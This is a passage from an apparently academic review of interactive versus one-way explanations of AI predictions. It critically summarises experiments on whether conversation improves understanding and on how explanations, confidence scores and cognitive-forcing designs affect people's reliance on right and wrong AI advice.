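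Each of these solutions gives some of the choice back to the system. If the software always suggests the next question, the user may just follow a sequence the designer chose, much as she would on a fixed page. A suggestion is most useful when it responds to a mistake she has made, as in the example of the applicant with seven loans. The Explanation Navigator does something similar when a question shows that the user expects too much of a chart.

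### Conversations that are hard to repeat

Two people with identical loan applications could have quite different conversations. One asks about debt and learns that cutting it from 32% to 18% of her income would get her the loan. The other asks only about his salary and leaves believing he has no chance. The bank could not easily show that it had given them the same explanation.

This also makes the systems hard to test. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues point out that the user's replies are part of the method, and that a small change in wording can change a language model's output a lot. They suggest using language models in place of users during development, since human studies are slow and expensive. But language models were poor stand-ins for people in Hong and Roth's experiment, so developers who rely on simulated users could build a system that works mainly for language models.

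Other parts of the problem are easier to fix. Labarta and colleagues propose that explanation software should record users' actions and the model, data and settings behind each reply, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that the user can check and share. If the bank added the same few facts to every summary, such as the smallest changes that would lead to approval, both applicants would at least get those facts.

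Speed matters too. Labarta and colleagues cite research suggesting that software should respond within about a second to avoid interrupting people's thinking, and some explanation methods take far longer than others to run. TalkToModel typically replies in under two seconds. A system that has to repeat each test on a language model could be much slower.

### Whether explanation can fail between honest, rational parties

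Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*. They argue that an explanation can fail even if both parties are honest, want it to succeed and communicate perfectly, because they may run out of time before finding common ground.

In this model, the explainer has a network of concepts and needs to explain one of them. To do so, the explainer must find a concept the listener already knows and show how the two are connected. For example, an engineer explaining a random forest to a doctor might do well to start with the idea of a second opinion, but could easily start with the mathematics. The explainer tries one concept at a time and learns only whether the listener knows it. If the explainer has N concepts and the listener shares K of them, finding the first shared concept takes N ÷ (K + 1) attempts on average. With 100 concepts,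 that is 10 attempts if they share nine and 50 if they share one.

Each attempt has a cost, and neither party knows how much they have in common. Suppose they start out thinking that any amount of overlap is equally likely, from none to everything. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of success. If it fails, they have some reason to think they share less than they hoped, and the second attempt has a 1 in 3 chance. After t − 1 failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1 ÷ (t + 1). (Truong and colleagues' formula for the second attempt contains a small algebraic slip, but it doesn't affect their conclusion.)

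If a successful explanation is worth £10 and each attempt costs £1, the tenth attempt is worth only about 91p on average, so they should give up after nine failures. With one shared concept out of 100, they would give up without finding it 91% of the time. Even with nine shared concepts, they would fail 41% of the time.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that giving up can be rational, not that explanation is sometimes impossible, as the paper claims. In the model, an explainer who kept going would always find a shared concept if one existed. The result also depends on several assumptions, some of them very important.

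Truong and colleagues assume that every concept in the explainer's network connects directly to every other, and that the listener accepts any chain of connections, however long. Both assumptions make explaining easier, so Truong and colleagues argue that real explanations must be even harder, because people's knowledge is much less connected.

But the model also assumes that the listener can only say whether she knows the concept offered, which makes explaining much harder than it needs to be. In an ordinary conversation, the explainer could ask what she already knows, or whether she knows anything about a whole group of concepts. If each question rules out half of the remaining possibilities, seven questions are enough to find a shared concept among 99, provided there is one. At £1 a question, the explanation would be well worth attempting. The model leaves out much of what makes two-way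 explanation useful, so its result applies better to an explainer who keeps guessing concepts than to one who asks what the listener knows.

Truong and colleagues show that people who start out confident of having a certain amount in common persist for longer, because each failure rules out one concept without much reducing their estimate of how many they share. In their model, the explainer tries concepts in no particular order, but a system that remembers the user could start with such an estimate and try the most likely concepts first.

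Finally, in the model, an explanation either fully succeeds or fully fails. But our applicant could learn that her debts counted against her without following the rest of the calculation, and that might be all she needs to know.

If an explanation fails, Truong and colleagues say that people must either reject a useful prediction or accept it on trust. They recommend that AI systems earn that trust through a record of reliable performance. People can also check a prediction without understanding how the model made it. Our applicant could enter the changes she is considering and see whether the bank would approve the loan, and a loan officer could compare the model's past decisions with what borrowers later repaid.

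## Whether interaction improves understanding: the experiments

Most experiments comparing two-way explanations with one-way ones report that people understand more with two-way explanations. But in most of them, the two-way group also got more information or spent more time. Mindlin and colleagues gave both groups access to the same answers and found a moderate benefit from two-way explanations. A smaller experiment comparing a chatbot with written guidance found no clear difference, but it had too few people to rule out a benefit of the same size.

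### More time with an admissions algorithm

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. The interfaces differed in whether they showed the algorithm's internal workings, and in whether they had fixed charts or let people change an applicant's details and see the new decision. The researchers then tested participants' understanding with questions such as how a change to one attribute would affect the outcome.

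People did better on these questions with the interactive interfaces and also felt they understood more. Seeing the algorithm's workings improved their answers but did not make them feel they understood more.

People spent more time with the interactive interfaces, which could account for some of the improvement. They probably also got more information, since every applicant they invented produced a decision that the fixed charts may not have contained. The lack of a test beforehand, which Mindlin and colleagues criticised, matters less here because the groups being compared probably started with similar knowledge.

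### A human expert posing as a chatbot

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, kept the time roughly equal but not the information. They recruited 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore and showed them explanations of how neural networks classified images. Half saw explanations from LIME, which outlined the parts of the image that mattered most, and half saw explanations from Grad-CAM, which coloured those parts as a heatmap.

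Within each half, one group discussed an example explanation by text with what they believed was an AI system, but a human expert typed the replies. The other group read about the same example for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations.

Before and after this, everyone answered the same five questions. Each question showed an image that three networks had classified identically, along with an explanation for each network. Participants had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new images, so someone guessing at random would get a third of the questions right.

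| Explanation | Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |

With both methods, people who had a conversation improved by 12 percentage points more than people who read. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to only a little over half a question out of five.

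The test also measured something narrower than understanding a model. Zhang, Yang and Li considered an explanation sensible if it highlighted several distinctive parts of the animal and ignored the background, and they chose images where the more accurate networks had the more sensible explanations. A participant who learned this rule from the expert could have chosen better without being able to predict what any of the networks would do.

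The conversations do show how much a fixed explanation can leave unclear. Participants asked 397 questions, and only 16 were about how to read the picture. Nearly half were about what the explanation methods were and how they worked, and another 85 were about basic ideas in machine learning. Several people thought the heatmap showed actual heat. One asked, "how do they figure out the heat since the animal isn't generating heat".

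Zhang, Yang and Li had not expected questions like this, and a conversation is a good way to discover them. Once researchers know that people may mistake the colours for temperature, however, they can add "The colours show importance, not temperature" to the page. The experiment had no group that read a corrected page, so it compared people who got an expert's help with people who got none.

### When a chatbot gives the answers

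*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with real chatbots. The researchers divided 60 people into three equal groups. One group talked to LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that handles images and text. Another talked to EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that the researchers had trained further on conversations about explanations. LLaVA-1.5 and its successors had written these conversations, and a separate program had removed replies that seemed false. The third group read for 15 minutes.

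The test again had five questions about which of three networks was best. The explanations came from four methods, with five people in each group seeing each one. These are the averages across the four:

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 45% | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% |
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% |

The groups' improvements differed significantly (p = .007). On LIME and Grad-CAM explanations, people who talked to EMCEE gained 16 and 12 points, respectively, about as much as people had gained from the human expert. Each of these figures comes from only five people, so they are weak evidence that a chatbot can replace an expert, but they don't suggest that a human is essential.

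Users of both chatbots could ask anything they liked, but EMCEE's users improved by 13 points more than LLaVA-1.5's. LLaVA-1.5's users improved by only 6 points more than the readers. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and rated about 83% of EMCEE's and 72% of LLaVA-1.5's as factually correct. All of these differences are uncertain because the groups were so small, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from what the chatbot told people, and that being able to ask questions helped less by itself.

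### A dialogue without a comparison group

Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) claim in *INTERROLANG* that people predicted models' outputs more reliably from a dialogue than from a single explanation. Their system extends TalkToModel to models that process text. One model identified offensive tweets, another answered yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and a third sorted lines of conversation into types such as questions and requests.

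In the simulation test, participants saw a text without the model's output. The system showed them explanations one at a time in random order, and after each one they could either guess the output or go on to the next. They typically took about four turns to decide. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 95% depending on which kind of explanation they had seen, and was highest when they had seen a reason written in ordinary sentences.

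The evidence doesn't support the claim that interaction improves understanding. Only six people took this test, four of whom helped write the paper. No group had to guess the model's predictions after a single explanation, so we can't tell whether interaction made the guesses more accurate. Feldhus and colleagues point out that people rarely found one explanation sufficient, but people may ask for more without needing them.

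As in the early test of Anchor, people could also score well just by knowing the true answers, since the tweet model was right 81% of the time and the question-answering model 72%. Some explanations also made the model's output almost obvious, such as an example in the paper saying that a tweet contains "multiple instances of insults related to body shaming".

Participants in this test could choose when to stop but not which explanation came next, so the test was closer to paging through a report than to having a conversation.

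### Choosing questions or reading the same answers

The experiment by Mindlin and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of interaction. Their model was a random forest that used personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. During the learning phase, participants guessed the model's prediction for a person, saw the real prediction with explanations, and then predicted the output for a slightly altered version of that person. One group chose which questions to ask, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed. The other group received a report that gave all the answers, always in the same order.

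The question group did better on the final test, which people took without any explanations (p = 0.004). The researchers plotted the scores without giving averages, but their test statistic gives a rough effect size. A randomly chosen person from the question group would outscore a randomly chosen report reader about 65% of the time (50% would mean no difference), a benefit of about half a standard deviation.

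The reported p-value appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, still fairly strong evidence. For the first test, taken before anyone had seen an explanation, the same conversion gives about 0.54. The question group may therefore have started slightly ahead, although that difference was not significant.

The number of people left out of the analysis is a bigger concern. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107, of whom 53 had chosen questions and 54 had read the report. They excluded people who rushed, didn't finish or failed the attention checks. They also excluded anyone who justified a final answer by citing "Work Life Balance", an attribute with random values that the model ignored. This last rule removes people for misunderstanding the model, although the experiment was supposed to measure understanding. The two groups ended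 up almost the same size, so the exclusions probably didn't favour either much, but an analysis of all participants who finished would be more convincing.

The advantage appeared only in the final test. During the learning phase, the two groups predicted the altered cases about equally well, and they did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood or how confident they were. Among report readers, scores on the first and last tests were positively correlated (0.43), and many didn't change their predictions at all. The question group's scores showed no significant correlation. Perhaps the readers could follow the report while they had it but went back to common sense once it was gone.

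### What the best learners asked

Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 people in the question group who improved most with 15 who didn't improve or got worse. The best learners asked more questions. They usually began with the most important attributes and then asked what would happen if individual attributes changed. The others more often started with individual attributes and moved on sooner.

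Using the more successful approach, our loan applicant would first look at the importance list, see that debt matters most, and then check how her score changes with debt. This order seems sensible because the list narrows down what to investigate and the second step shows what the list leaves out. But the comparison can't show that the order caused the improvement, because people who were more interested in the task may have asked more questions and also learned more for other reasons. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to different orders.

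Both the best and the worst learners rated the questions about changing one attribute as the least useful. If the researchers had used these ratings to choose which questions to keep, they might have removed the ones the best learners relied on.

Mindlin and colleagues suggest that interaction helped because people had to think about what to ask. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the experiment, is that people skimmed a long report but read short answers properly. To test which explanation is right, researchers could add a third group who see the same short answers one at a time, in an order that another participant chose. If that group did as well as the people who asked the questions, breaking up the report would be enough to explain the benefit.

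The benefit may also depend on the kind of model. In a preliminary study, Mindlin and colleagues used medical data with 80 computer science students, who struggled to remember the numerical thresholds. They switched to the income data partly because most of its attributes were categories, such as type of occupation. Our bank's model, which depends on exact figures for income and debt, might be harder to learn in the same way.

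### A chatbot against written guidance

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared a language model assistant with a good fixed alternative. The 42 participants, who all had experience making decisions at work, learned about a model that predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, time of day and season. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds.

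Everyone saw the same charts of how each input affected the prediction and practised on 16 cases with feedback. One group could also ask the assistant about the charts and the model. The other could open a list of written questions and answers, based on common questions from a pretest and the topics the assistant was designed to cover. Neither the assistant nor the list was available during the test.

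| Measure | Assistant | Written guidance | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | .63 |
| Areas of large error identified | 34% | 31% | .55 |
| Average error when predicting rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | .64 |

Random guessing would have scored 20% on the first measure and 17% on the second, so both groups had probably learned something. Both also predicted rentals better than the model, whose average error was 120.6. But the experiment had no group without help, so it cannot show whether the assistant or the written guidance contributed to this.

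Kruschel and colleagues are too confident when they say that, because the observed effect was small, they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. With 42 people, the observed effect could easily be far from the true one. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95% confidence interval for understanding that runs from about half a standard deviation in favour of the written guidance to three quarters in favour of the assistant. The benefit Mindlin and colleagues found falls inside that range, and an experiment of this size would detect a benefit that large less than half the time.

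Research on systems that explain other things has also had mixed results. Mindlin and colleagues report that Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp found that interactive explanations can improve understanding but take longer and can leave people less satisfied. Axelsson and Skantze built a system that adapted its presentations about art to the listener, but they did not find that adapting consistently improved understanding.

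### Why the results differ

The table compares the five experiments that had a one-way group.

| Experiment | People analysed | Same information? | Same time? | Source of the answers | Did the two-way group understand more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 199 | Probably not | No | New predictions from the algorithm | Yes |
| Zhang, Yang and Li | 120 | No | Roughly | Human expert | Yes |
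| Mindlin and colleagues | 107 | Yes | Not fixed | Preset answers | Yes |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 60 | No | Roughly | Chatbots | Yes |
| Kruschel and colleagues | 42 | Mostly | Not fixed | Language model | No clear difference |

Only Mindlin and colleagues gave both groups access to exactly the same answers. Kruschel and colleagues came close, but their assistant could query the model about a particular case, an option that readers of the written guidance did not have. The Explanation Navigator experiment, like the two image studies, gave its groups different information, since the chat groups learned things about the charts that the other group never read.

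The two fairest comparisons, taken alone, may not disagree. Mindlin and colleagues' result corresponds to a benefit of about 0.5 standard deviations and Kruschel and colleagues' to one of about 0.15, but the experiments were so small that this gap could easily be due to chance. They also measured different things: in one, people predicted the model's output for whole cases, and in the other, they answered multiple-choice questions about how individual inputs affected it.

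Whether people had help during the test doesn't explain the difference either. Mindlin and colleagues, Kruschel and colleagues, and the researchers in both image studies all removed the help before the test. The image studies kept only the explanations that people had to judge.

How much people used the interactive features is a more likely reason. In Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, people in the question group had to click on a question to see any explanation. In the image studies, the conversation was the only thing to do at that stage, and people each put about seven questions to the human expert and nine to the chatbots. Kruschel and colleagues' assistant was an optional panel beside the charts, and people made only modest use of it in sessions that lasted 74 minutes on average. An assistant can't help people who don't open it, and one on a bank's website would probably be optional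 too.

The quality of the one-way explanation could matter just as much. The readers in the image studies had a page full of unfamiliar terms and nobody to explain them. The report in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment had the right answers but presented them all at once. Kruschel and colleagues' written guidance was short enough to look things up in and answered questions people had actually asked, so a conversation had less to add. The charts may also have been clear enough for this task, as the researchers suggest.

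Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger experiment that would separate some of these possibilities. It would compare the assistant, the written guidance and no help, and vary whether people see the charts and get feedback. They also plan to include a model whose workings people can't see, and to check whether people who use the assistant more learn differently. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation, they would need about 64 people in each group they compare. For a benefit half that size, which could still be worthwhile for a bank with thousands of applicants, they would need about 250.

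## How explanations affect trust in right and wrong predictions

An explanation can change what people do with a prediction even if it teaches them nothing about the model. A loan officer who finds the model's reasons convincing will accept more of its correct predictions, and probably more of its wrong ones too. The bank needs trust calibration, which means that her trust matches how likely the model is to be right, ideally in each case. In most of the experiments below, one-way explanations did little to improve calibration. The clearest exceptions are tasks where the explanation lets people check the answer itself.

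### How more trust can raise accuracy without better judgement

For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers determine how often a person with AI help is right. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the rate at which people follow it when it is right, and b the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong. People end up right when they follow a right prediction or reject a wrong one, so:

joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

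Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 of 100 past applicants, and loan officers review all of them with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed (a) | 85% (68 of 80) | 95% (76 of 80) |
| Wrong predictions followed (b) | 60% (12 of 20) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Right final decisions | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Accuracy rises from 0.76 to 0.80, so the bank could truthfully say that explanations improved decisions. But the officers now follow 16 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12. The gap between a and b, a simple measure of how well they tell right advice from wrong, falls from 25 points to 15. The standard measure from signal detection theory, which allows for a general tendency to accept advice, hardly changes (0.78 to 0.80). On either measure, accuracy rose because the officers followed the model more often, not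 because they judged it better. Following it every time would also have given an accuracy of 0.80.

With a worse model that was right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower joint accuracy from 62.5% to 57.5%.

To do better than the AI alone, people have to correct more of its errors than they spoil right predictions, so (1 − p)(1 − b) must be greater than p(1 − a). The officers corrected 8 errors and spoiled 12 right predictions without explanations, and corrected 4 and spoiled 4 with them. If explanations had raised a to 95% and left b at 60%, the officers would have corrected 8, spoiled 4 and got 84 right.

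Improving on a model's accuracy gets harder as the model gets better. If a model is right 95 times in 100 and officers follow 95% of its right predictions, they reject almost five right ones, so they have to catch all five of its errors to be more accurate than the model alone.

When there are more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't tell people which one is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, gets 82% right with the AI, while Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, gets 55%. They rely on the AI equally well, so the difference in their results comes from their own skill.

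Fok and Weld also object to counting every accepted error as overreliance. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications and the model predicts that both will repay. The first repays and the second defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have accepted the model's prediction for the first applicant and rejected it for the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she had reason to expect the model to do better than she would. This standard is closer to what calibration means, but it is harder to measure because researchers would have to estimate how well the officer and the model would each do on similar cases. The experiments below mostly count how often people accept errors.

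### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Several early experiments reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right alone and 75% with help, while the AI got 87%. Anything that persuaded those people to follow the AI more often would have raised their score.

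Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

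On the beer reviews, people got 82% right alone and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score got 89%, and people who also saw an explanation got 88%. On all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations never significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence score.

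On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Our loan officers' table shows the same pattern, except that here the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task without help, and everyone learned after each review whether the AI had been right, so they may have become warier of it.

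Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, the explanations highlighted only the text that supported the AI's answer. When it was lower, they also highlighted text that supported the opposite answer. As the researchers had hoped, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But doubting a prediction helps only if the person can then do better than the AI, and people's decisions did not improve significantly.

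Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found the same problem. They asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, each person chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half the participants chose without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI was right on 75% of these cases, and people were right on 65%.

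Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. They chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when its confidence was below 60%. Participants without this information trusted the AI about equally at every confidence level. Showing the confidence score clearly improved calibration, but it did not improve final decisions. Cases that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too, and people were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. When the AI was very confident, people mostly agreed with it already.

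In a follow-up experiment, the researchers showed a feature importance chart in place of the confidence score. People who saw the chart did not trust confident predictions noticeably more than doubtful ones, and they did not differ significantly from people who saw only the prediction (p = .66). But each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The chart contained the information people needed. If the bars for and against a high income nearly cancel out, the model is close to undecided. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suspect that people looked at whether the largest bars made sense instead. Marital status often had the largest bar, and it seemed like a sensible reason whether or not the model was confident. An officer at our bank could make the same mistake with two declined applicants who scored 59 and 30. Debt might top both lists, and she would have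 to add up all the contributions to see that one decision was much closer than the other.

### Explanations that highlight the wrong part of a photo

If people use explanations to judge predictions, an obviously bad explanation should make them sceptical. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested this with 1,058 people who guessed strangers' ages from photographs. Most participants saw a model's prediction before guessing, and some also saw a heatmap of the parts of the photo that supposedly mattered most to the prediction.

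The accurate heatmaps came from the model that made the predictions and highlighted details such as the area around the eyes. A second set came from a faulty model, which the researchers had trained on photos whose background brightness varied with the person's age. These often highlighted the background as well as the face. The third set was random and highlighted areas near the edge of the photo. All three sets accompanied predictions from the same good model.

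| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and accurate heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and faulty model's heatmap | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's predictions made people more accurate, but none of the heatmaps made a significant further difference. The bad heatmaps also didn't significantly reduce trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's. A sizeable loss of trust is still possible, because the confidence interval allowed for random heatmaps moving people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the prediction. Introducing the AI as a teammate called Pat, with a picture, led to the same average error as showing the accurate heatmaps.

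People rated the accurate heatmaps 5.4 out of 7 and the random ones 4.7. The question covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, so some people may have rated only how easy the heatmaps were to read.

Ignoring a bad heatmap was also sensible in this experiment, because the predictions shown with it were as good as those shown to everyone else. One participant thought the AI had done badly at recognising faces, but found the ages mostly believable and "sort of went with it". Outside an experiment, a heatmap that highlights the wall behind someone suggests that the model has learned something irrelevant. We can't tell from this study whether people would still ignore such a heatmap if the predictions were visibly bad too.

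### When an explanation makes an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld account for these results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. For example, a person who wants to know whether a maze has a way out would normally have to search for one. If an AI answers yes and draws the route, she can just check whether it crosses a wall. Finding a solution also takes far longer than checking one in many computer science problems.

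An importance list describes how the model reached its answer but doesn't show that the answer is right. A loan officer can't tell from the −8 for debt whether our applicant would repay. Even a sensible reason can lead the model to a wrong answer, and it can also reach a right answer for a silly reason. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, whether people can use an explanation to check the answer matters more than whether it faithfully describes the model's reasoning. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students could check worked mathematics solutions regardless of how the language model had arrived at them.

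Fok and Weld's table of earlier research covers 29 decision tasks. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those 24, people with AI help did not do better than both the AI alone and people alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so without explanations. In all five tasks where the explanations did let people verify the answer, people with AI help did better than both.

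This perfect match is less convincing than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published, and the classification requires judgement. They acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. For example, readers can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but they can't confirm that a whole film review is positive from one highlighted sentence.

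Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the likely reward, and copy the answer when checking isn't worth it. They tested this idea with mazes. If it is right, explanations should reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

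In their first study, 340 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone were. Half the participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. The route made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it clearly reduced overreliance.

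The later studies varied the effort and the reward:

- People followed the AI's errors more often when they got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") than when they saw it drawn. The written directions seemed no better than having no explanation.
- When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, and the researchers had not registered a prediction in advance.
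- Overreliance fell when the bonus for each correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

This is good evidence that people don't copy AI systems simply because they see an explanation. But in these mazes, the AI's wrong routes always went through a wall, so every wrong explanation contained visible proof of the error that people only had to find. A wrong prediction about a borrower comes with no such proof. The importance list for one of the cannery workers in our earlier example would correctly show that the model counted her as having no time in her current job. To see the mistake, the officer would have to know how the cannery's contracts work.

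### Making people think before they see the advice

If an answer is hard to check, a designer can try to make people form their own view first. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested them with photos of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a lower-carbohydrate replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. For each replacement it suggested, it gave the carbohydrate reduction and the flavour similarity.

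In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with its confidence. The forcing designs delayed the advice by making people click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The researchers analysed results from 199 people.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
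| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The formula suggests this is because people caught more of the AI's errors but also seem to have rejected more of its good advice, which was three times as common as the errors. By a rough calculation from the table, people were correct on about 72% of the meals the AI got right with the ordinary designs, and about 67% with the forcing designs. On the meals the AI got wrong, people with no AI still did far better than either group.

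People's ratings of their trust in the AI's suggestions did not differ significantly between the ordinary designs (3.9 out of 5) and the forcing designs (3.7), so these ratings would not have revealed the improvement.

Asking people to answer first doesn't always help, either. In Chu and colleagues' study, people who guessed each person's age before seeing the prediction had an average error of 8.5 years, compared with 8.4 for people who saw the prediction straight away. Participants in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment also predicted first, but without a confidence score they trusted doubtful predictions as much as confident ones. People who answer first can compare their answer with the AI's, but they can't tell from the comparison which is right.

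### Length, sources and contradictions in language models' answers

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and people may take a long, fluent explanation as a sign that the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o were correct. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation but not the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

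People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The overestimate was probably larger than it would be in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct. People used to chatbots getting most things right would guess too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, because the researchers varied length separately.

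They also varied how certain the explanations sounded. When the wording matched the model's confidence, with less certain wording for low-confidence answers, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits the earlier results with confidence scores. A model's confidence helps people calibrate their trust if they can see it and it is a reasonable guide to whether the model is right.

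*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) looked at explanations together with sources and contradictions. In a preliminary study, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 cases, and people agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people agreed with it in 9. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.2 out of 7) as when they agreed with a right one (6.0). After the researchers encouraged them to question ChatGPT further, people changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

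Checking sources seemed to help more. Over the whole study, people gave a right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One question involved putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each square after that. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first, then found the mistake by checking a source. A source lets people check the answer to a factual question, much as a drawn route lets them check the answer to a maze. But people who choose to look things up may also be more careful, so a study this small can't show how much the sources themselves helped.

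The main experiment controlled which answers came with explanations or sources. Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had got right. For each question, they saw an answer from an AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. This makes p 0.5, so the formula simplifies to joint accuracy = 0.5 + (a − b) ÷ 2. Trusting all of Theta's answers more, whether right or wrong, therefore doesn't raise joint accuracy. It rises only if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

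Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. In the preliminary study, for example, ChatGPT said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted them twice. A reader can spot such a contradiction without knowing the subject, but has no such clue when a wrong explanation is consistent.

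Outside evidence can also make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using retrieved passages were, on average, more than 60% confident in their wrong judgements. They were more confident in both their right and wrong judgements than people who had only a language model's explanation.

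## What interaction does to reliance, decisions and time

With a two-way explanation, a loan officer who doubts a prediction can test it, for instance by changing the applicant's details. Liu and colleagues found that people given two-way explanations did not make significantly better decisions or follow significantly fewer wrong predictions than people given one-way explanations, even though being able to test predictions ought to help people catch wrong ones. A later experiment compared several two-way systems with one another, and the people who questioned a language model followed the most wrong predictions.

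### Judging defendants with sliders

Liu and colleagues used three tasks. In one, people predicted whether a US defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using the COMPAS records that a ProPublica article on machine bias made well known. In the third, they read a short online biography and guessed which of five professions the person had. Each task had 1,296 participants, all online workers.

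The one-way explanation showed the model's prediction and coloured the inputs that counted for or against it. The two-way version also let people change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. The two-way version also listed each input's numerical weight, so the groups using it got a little more information.

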